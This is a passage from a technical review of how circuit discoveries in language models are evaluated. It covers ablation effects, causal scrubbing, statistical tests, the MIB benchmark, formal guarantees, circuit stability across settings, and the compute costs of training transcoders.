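A circuit's score can depend more on the type of ablation than on which circuit is tested. Seth and colleagues tested Mary-and-John circuits that three gradient methods had found in GPT-2 small. All three scored 1.00 when the rest of the model kept its corrupted activations, but 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when those activations were set to zero (zero ablation). The same change lowered the score of a circuit for this task in Gemma-2-2B from 1.00 to 0.24, but raised the score of one in Phi-2 from 0.98 to 1.00. A low score under zero ablation may partly reflect damage caused by the test.

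Researchers also have to decide whether to keep whole nodes or only the selected edges. If a circuit includes only one edge out of a head, a node-level test still keeps every edge out of that head. Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

Token positions raise a similar issue. The Mary-and-John circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads but only 1.1% of its head-and-position pairs. A test that keeps those heads active at every position lets them affect the output in ways the explanation doesn't cover. Keeping each head active only at its stated position is a stricter test.

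Even the order of averaging and dividing matters. Punzo and colleagues calculate a score for each prompt pair and average the scores, whereas Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, average the logit differences first and divide once. Suppose the corrupted logit difference is zero for two prompt pairs:

| Pair | Clean | Patched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
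| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Averaging the scores gives 2, while dividing the averages gives 2.75/2.25, or about 1.22. The second pair inflates the average score because its clean and corrupted values are so close. Punzo and colleagues limit this problem by searching for circuits only on pairs whose values differ by more than 0.5. Either kind of average can also hide failures, since scores of 0 and 2 average to a perfect 1.

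### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether the researcher has understood what they do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test both. The researcher first states what information each component's activation depends on. For example, the hypothesis might be that the S-Inhibition Heads carry only the position where the repeated name first appeared. The test then goes as follows:

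1. Take a prompt in which the repeated name first appeared in, say, second place.
2. Replace the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with their outputs on another random prompt in which the repeated name also first appeared in second place. The names can be different.
3. Replace every activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with its value on a random prompt.
4. Apply the same rule to the inputs of each component, working upstream.
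5. Average the model's loss over many such runs and compare it with the original loss.

If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should make little difference. This hypothesis should fail, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads also carry a signal about the name itself, which the second step would scramble. An ordinary faithfulness test would keep those heads intact, so it would not reveal the mistake.

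Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The hypothesis that everything is relevant passes automatically, because it leaves the test nothing to replace. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

### Which known circuits pass statistical tests

A faithfulness score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a good circuit into three strict statistical tests:

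- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time. The researchers allowed a deviation of ten percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. The researchers required a larger change than for 90% of such edges.

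The tests covered four circuits that researchers had found by hand and two in models compiled from known programs. One compiled model reverses a list, and the other calculates what proportion of its input is the letter x.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
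| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers. The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, the only model here trained for general use, and both failed every test.

Some of these failures are less damaging than they look. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would never score higher than the full model. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so backups can appear unnecessary, and Wang and colleagues deliberately included eight backup heads. Passing a test means only that it found no evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

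Still, the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges from the published Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the published later-year circuit, with little effect on their faithfulness.

The two GPT-2 circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits, where they were significantly more faithful than circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. However, corrupting the activations of either circuit did more damage than corrupting those of the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

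### Planted circuits and the MIB benchmark

Compiled models have known circuits, but they are very different from trained language models. As a middle ground, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to perform the Mary-and-John task through a circuit chosen in advance. It then measured how well each method distinguished that circuit's edges from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Patching every edge directly scored only 0.28, so measuring each edge's individual effect exactly does not guarantee finding the circuit.

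This model is part of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB. Its circuit track also covers four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. There is no known circuit to compare against in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. Each method ranks the model's edges or components, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

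CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f(k), and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. CPR is higher for circuits whose components help the model give the right answer, while CMD is lower for circuits that match the model, including the parts that make it less accurate.

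Suppose faithfulness is 1.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.5 over the other half. CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly at every size. CMD distinguishes the two cases because it is 0.5 here and 0 for a perfect match.

EAP-IG did best on average when the benchmark was launched. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Attribution patching of whole nodes scored 0.38, because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Keeping whole nodes therefore worsens a method's score on this benchmark, although it inflated the scores in Makou and colleagues' study.

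*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. Combining the scores of four methods raised CPR on that task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. The best CMD in the competition was 0.02, the same as Mueller and colleagues had already reported for patching every edge directly. That left little room for further progress on this model and task.

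### The current leaders

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported a much larger gain with MAttr, a method that learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, pushes the components outside a circuit of that size towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the ranking to raise the logit difference. MAttr came first on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

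A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote the answer, but they do not describe the whole mechanism. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR lets very high faithfulness at some sizes make up for low faithfulness at others. They also note that large circuits dominate the score. Half of it comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25.

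Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed in October 2026 that MAttr's advantage on CPR came mostly from this overshoot. They compared its node rankings with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set. Across twelve model-task combinations, CMD averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random edge rankings score about 0.7, so MAttr's circuits matched the model poorly by this measure. But MAttr's curve rose earlier, which makes it better at finding small circuits that can perform the task.

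JuntaLearner tests sets of components together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold some later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. In the Mary-and-John circuit, where backup heads can compensate for the Name Movers, ordinary patching gave the Name Movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Holding later components fixed in some of the tests changed the effects to 1.16 and 0.60, correctly ranking the Name Movers above their backups.

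Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much removing a task's circuit reduces performance on that task and on others. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest disrupted four of five tasks about as much as removing the heads chosen by the best methods. For three tasks, however, it disrupted the other tasks more than the intended one. Those heads are apparently general-purpose, so a large drop in performance on a task doesn't show that the circuit is specific to that task.

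With one setting per model, JuntaLearner was only slightly better than patching every head directly. Its main advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97. On the smaller models it was slower than direct patching.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

All these scores come from a finite sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the model on one input can fail on a nearly identical one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers two guarantees that cover infinitely many cases.

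The first covers a continuous region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ, for every input z in the region

Here f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full network's output, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The components outside the circuit are fixed at constant values such as zero.

The second guarantee covers the values used for patching. On a given image, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output for every set of values that the missing components could take on inputs in the region. A researcher then doesn't have to assume that zero or the average is a fair value to patch in.

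To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. For instance, if the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the two outputs differ by 0.3x, a single calculation is enough to prove that the difference never exceeds 0.33. For the second guarantee, they run a separate input through the full network and use the resulting values for the components missing from the circuit.

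The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs. The table shows how often the circuits found with sampled inputs satisfied the first guarantee. The proved circuits all satisfy it by construction.

| Images | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Time to find proved circuit |
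|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The robust circuits were therefore only slightly larger, but finding them took far more computation than the sampled search, which averaged less than half a second. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation satisfied the second guarantee only 33% to 63% of the time.

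### What monotonicity adds

A proof that a circuit matches the model doesn't prove that the circuit is as small as it could be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality, which they illustrate with a network of six components. The network adds up its components' outputs and returns 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and ⊕ means this kind of addition:

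- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network simply returns x₂.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
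| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

In the second example, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop too early.

A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, a search that removes components one at a time cannot end with a circuit from which a whole group could still be removed. If removing the group were safe, removing just one of its members would also be safe, and the search would already have removed that member. A single pass is therefore enough to reach a subset-minimal circuit.

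Ordinary faithfulness is not monotonic. In the example, v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Shi and colleagues found the same thing in the Mary-and-John circuit, whose faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell as they removed edges. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both of their guarantees makes the test monotonic under two conditions: the patching region must include the input region, and any combination of activations from different inputs must be possible. The second condition is hard to meet because activations in a real network tend to vary together.

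Monotonicity also helps show how far a circuit is from the smallest possible one. If leaving out both components A and B always breaks the circuit, every valid circuit must contain at least one of them. The researchers can collect many such groups and use them to calculate a minimum size. Some of the circuits they found had this size, so no smaller circuit could have met the same requirements.

### Compact proofs and the distance to language models

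*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to measure how well small transformers are understood. These transformers read a short list of numbers and output the largest. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million lists.

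Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof can check how strongly the model attends to each number and how reliably it copies it. These checks involve single numbers and pairs, which are far fewer than the possible lists. The proof then combines the results, assuming the worst case for anything left unexplained, to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model.

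A shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee of a model's accuracy, because it relies more on worst-case assumptions. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a better guarantee. A wrong account cannot produce a false guarantee, only a weak one or none. This makes the approach stricter than a faithfulness score, which can be high even when the explanation is wrong.

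The main obstacle to a proof is the small, irregular part of the weights that no explanation covers. A proof has to assume that the errors from this part all push in the worst direction, and they compound from one step of the calculation to the next. This problem was already serious in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs.

Both kinds of proof are very far from covering a large language model, so the evidence for circuits in these models still comes from samples. Hadad and colleagues worked with small image classifiers and say that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Their guarantee for a small region would also be less useful for text, because changing one word usually replaces its vector with a distant one. Checking every input is also infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of only four tokens.

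## Whether a second analysis finds the same circuit

A faithfulness score evaluates a circuit that someone has already found, but it doesn't show whether a second researcher studying the same model and behaviour would find the same one. Two problems can lead the researchers to different circuits. The first is non-identifiability, which means that several circuits fit the evidence equally well and would still do so with unlimited data. The second is instability, which means that a method returns different circuits for different samples of prompts, and more data might fix this.

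An OR gate causes the first problem, because the circuit needs only one of the gate's inputs and more prompts of the same kind will never give a reason to choose one over the other. An edge whose average effect is just above the cutoff causes the second problem. The edge may drop out of the circuit in an unlucky sample, but with a large enough sample it will be clear whether it belongs.

### Several explanations of one network

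Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combining the results. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if the algorithms differ, or if the algorithm is the same but is located in different parts of the network.

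The first strategy was to list the subnetworks, keep those that computed the function without error, and then look for logic gates whose values matched the neurons' activations. The second was to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. The test for a match was to change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agreed.

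Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many subnetworks made no errors, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, the researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR and found perfect implementations of each in several places. Since all these explanations scored perfectly, the researchers could not have chosen between them by using a larger sample or a stricter threshold.

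How much this matters depends on the researcher's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone making a claim about which steps the network takes needs some further reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

### Different samples of the same task

Even an exactly measured effect varies from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

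Such noise matters most for edges near the cutoff. Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.100 and the cutoff is 0.095. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.05, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.005 and falls below the cutoff in about 16% of samples. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it falls below the cutoff in about 31%.

The researchers then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In one test they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, or drawing from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all.

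| What changed | Average overlap | Outputs that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under bootstrapping.

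The order of the rows is surprising, because two new samples should differ about as much as two bootstrapped samples of the same size. Other conditions may have differed. The paraphrase test left out one task, and the circuits' error rates differed widely. The table therefore supports the claim that EAP-IG can be unstable more strongly than the claim that bootstrapping changes a circuit more than new prompts do.

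Changing the method's settings on fixed data had larger effects. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG returned 28 edges and another returned 10. They shared three, an overlap of 0.086. The index slightly exaggerates the disagreement, since the overlap would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. On the Mary-and-John task, the lowest overlap, 0.071, was between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge. But both circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence that the task has two good circuits.

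Méloux and colleagues do not infer non-identifiability from these results. Some of the variation may come from small samples or from errors in the gradient estimates, and better methods could reduce both.

### Different but defensible settings

Before tracing a circuit, a researcher has to choose a search method, an ablation and a measure of success, and several options are usually defensible. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven such choices in combination for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They were the search objective, the ablation, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the threshold that sets the circuit's size, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale registered the plan before the main run in August 2026 and also drafted an abstract for each of the two possible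 results, so that neither could look like a surprise.

The question arose because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could be one source for that description. Mahale therefore wrote a fixed program that turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

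The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold rule, and the other 7,561 each produced one. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. These two statements contradict each other about where the behaviour comes from.

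Mahale defines the flip rate as the probability that two different combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n_c is the number of combinations that lead to statement c, and N is the total. The table shows the flip rate for all circuits and how it changes under various restrictions.

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All usable combinations | 73.2% |
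| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Statement leaves out circuit size | 57.3% |
| Statement leaves out size, and circuits have equal size | 27.1% |

The metric mattered more than any other single choice. The prompt sample hardly mattered, since fixing the seed lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and even a 10-edge circuit contained in a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%, which lowers the median overlap. The 27.1% figure, however, is more favorable because of the largest circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs led to different statements when the statement included the size class.

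Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding whether such evidence is fit to file with a regulator:

share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. At the loosest tolerance in the plan, 20%, the most common statement would need a share of 80%, but it had only 41.1%. Even a simplified statement with two possible versions reached only 72.9%. The criterion spares the regulator from deciding which analysis is right. It does require a decision about which analyses are defensible, and the result could change if some of them were left out.

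Discovered circuits still contain information. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Across all sizes, random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than discovered ones, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP and always leads to the same statement.

The study covers one model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and these failures were uneven, so one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the usable circuits instead of a quarter. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M, another small model, but had not yet run it.

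### Different edges, same function

Makou and colleagues argued in June 2026 that circuits with low overlap often do the same thing, which would make the low overlap matter less. They used one search method, ACDC, and varied how common the prompts' words were in the training data. The task was to copy from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

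In the largest model, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Circuits therefore differed almost as much within a band as across bands. Three circuits extracted from one band shared only 21% to 27% of their edges, yet each performed about as well on the test prompts for the other two as on its own.

The main test of function was whether the accuracy gain from edges selected in only one condition transferred to the others. The researchers started with the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions (four bands and a mixed control), then added those selected in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in their own condition and 73 in the others. If these edges did something specific to rare or common words, the gain in the other conditions should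 have been much lower.

A control experiment showed that the test can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to answer by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised pair, depending on the first token. Circuits for the two routes had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one route did not help on the other.

But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits found on common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and tended to contain the edges of the circuits for common words.

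In another test, the researchers took the original model and replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value on a prompt from another band. At the most effective layer, the models above 70 million parameters gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Replacing it with a value from the same band worked equally well. The models therefore store the answer in a common format for rare and frequent words. But the most effective layer was usually near the output, where the model may already have computed the answer, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model computed it. The test also didn't involve the extracted circuits.

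### Do the two findings conflict?

Both studies also checked whether two circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. For models above 70 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found agreement on 78% to 93% of prompts, while Mahale found agreement on 60%. Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

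A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, so knowing that one circuit got a prompt right barely helps predict whether another did.

The same correction makes the higher figures less impressive. Makou and colleagues' circuits were right on an average of 88% of prompts in Pythia-1.4B and 96% in Pythia-410M. Two circuits that were each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on about 92%. Agreement of 78% to 93% is therefore close to what would be expected by chance, and the main evidence that the circuits are equivalent is the transfer test.

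The findings are compatible because the researchers compared different sets of circuits. Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the method, and their circuits above 70 million parameters all retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method as well, and included circuits that barely worked. A third of the usable circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right on about 51% of prompts. Circuits that cannot do the task are not serious rival explanations of how the model does it.

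Poor circuits may not be the whole explanation, since kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were right about 95% of the time. But circuits that accurate make few errors to compare. A transfer test restricted to the accurate circuits in Mahale's grid would be more informative. Until someone runs one, it is reasonable to believe that a single method can return many circuits that work equally well, and that changing the method may also change what the circuits do.

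### Circuits reflect the mix of prompts

Most search methods average their scores over a dataset, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false. They combined equal numbers of addition problems and questions about boxes, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this mixed dataset and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits on each task.

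| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit was useless on the other task's prompts, yet the mixed prompts produced one circuit that was faithful on both. This circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms, since 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. Its high scores did not reveal the combination.

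The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the other failures may be small, because any shortfall larger than the estimated sampling noise counted as a failure.

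Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. This supports Makou and colleagues' view that structural comparison alone is not enough, although here many differences between circuits did affect performance. Word frequency may change a model's mechanism less than syntax or position does.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts whose important edges are similar and then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. Among the seven pairs of variants that did not transfer at all, the new circuits showed a clear division between the variants in four and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. In the tests within a task, the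 researchers also told the program how many groups to make, which they could do only because they already knew the variants. The groups are therefore best used as hypotheses to test.

### Keeping the edges that recur

One response to a circuit that changes from sample to sample is to keep only the parts that appear consistently. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied this idea to EAP-IG. They computed the scores on 10 bootstrapped datasets and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, meaning that these edges seemed to help the right answer in some samples and hurt it in others.

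Their filter calculates an interval for each edge:

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its 10 scores. It keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a set threshold. The filter is more lenient than it looks, because σ already estimates the uncertainty from the limited number of prompts. Dividing by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow for that purpose. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03 passes with a threshold of zero, although its sign is quite uncertain.

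The filter had a mixed effect on faithfulness. On the validation data, it improved CPR, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, in all six combinations of model and task. It worsened CMD, which measures how far a circuit departs from the model, in four of the six. Nikankin and colleagues did not report whether the filtered circuits varied less from sample to sample, so the results don't show that the filter solves the original problem.

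Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about stability itself. Their procedure works with any search method that returns a list of components or edges:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the search on every smaller dataset and count how often it includes each component.
3. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, and exclude it if its share is below 1 − τ.
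4. Otherwise abstain, which in practice leaves the component out.

The guarantee covers any change to the original dataset that adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts. When the procedure deletes prompts at random, it deletes all r of the changed ones with probability pʳ, and the altered dataset then looks the same as the original. A component's share of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which gives

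r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Deleting 99% of the prompts raises it to 59, but the search then needs a dataset large enough to work with one prompt in a hundred. The vote shares are estimates from 1,000 smaller datasets, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The formula guarantees only that a certified decision keeps a majority of the votes within this radius, although Anani and colleagues describe the decision as unchanged. Suppose the search always includes a component, and someone then adds a prompt that makes the search drop the component whenever the prompt is present. With p = 0.6, the component's share of the votes falls from 100% to 60%. That is still a majority, but a new run with τ = 0.95 would abstain.

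The certificate covers only changes to the prompts. It doesn't cover changes to the ablation or search method, which made much more difference than the prompt sample in Mahale's study. It also doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method that returned the same edges for any data would get a perfect certificate. Certification could even make a circuit worse. If the search includes one of two interchangeable components in half the runs and the other in the rest, neither reaches the threshold and the certified circuit omits both.

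That did not seem to cause much harm in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, the certified circuit matched the accuracy of an ordinary EAP-IG circuit with 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%. On the later-year task it needed 1% instead of 4%. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% on a harder version of the Mary-and-John task, whose prompts were unlike those used for the search. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because the researchers tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best setting. In a separate experiment on image classifiers, repeated searches on different kinds of data found more similar circuits with the new method in most cases.

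With 1,000 smaller datasets, certification adds an overhead of about 2.4 times, because the program can store each prompt's scores and reuse them. A search such as ACDC would not allow this reuse, because each decision depends on the earlier ones. Anani and colleagues expect their method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on any.

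## Cost and coverage in large models

The circuits that researchers have tested most thoroughly come from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Current models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Using attribution graphs on one of them takes four kinds of resources, and the amount needed of each grows with different factors.

| Cost | How often it arises | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
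| Training the replacement model | Once per model | Features, layers, width and training tokens |
| Computing the graph | Once per prompt | Active features and prompt length |
| Reading the graph | Once per prompt | Nodes and edges left after pruning |
| Testing the graph | Once per claim | Number of perturbations and model size |

### Training the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for two open models from Google.

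| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |

A server with eight H100s would need about 26 hours to train the smaller model's CLT and 20 days to train the larger model's. The larger model has about 3.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT takes 18 times as much computation. Part of the increase comes from choosing to give the larger CLT 2.5 times as many features and train it on three times as many tokens. The rest comes from the larger model's width and depth. Its residual stream is about 1.6 times as wide, which lengthens every vector. It also has 42 layers instead of 26, and because a CLT feature writes to all later layers, each feature needs about 1.6 times as many vectors.

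Actual training runs can take much longer than estimated. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. Scaling down the Gemma estimates gives only about 20 H100-hours. Those estimates assume that the chips use half their capacity for useful arithmetic, but CLT training also has to move large amounts of data between chips. Storing the model's activations on 300 million tokens would have taken about 20 terabytes, which compression reduced to around 4.

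Most features are inactive on any given token and contribute nothing to the output, so much of the arithmetic can be skipped. Draye and colleagues look up the decoder vectors of only the active features. For a CLT of this width, that is faster than the full calculation once fewer than about 100 features are active per token, which happened a third of the way through their training run.

Per-layer transcoders have far fewer decoder vectors per feature than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but they need more features to perform as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others. Tracing through a model's own neurons requires no transcoder training.

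### Computing, reading and testing a graph

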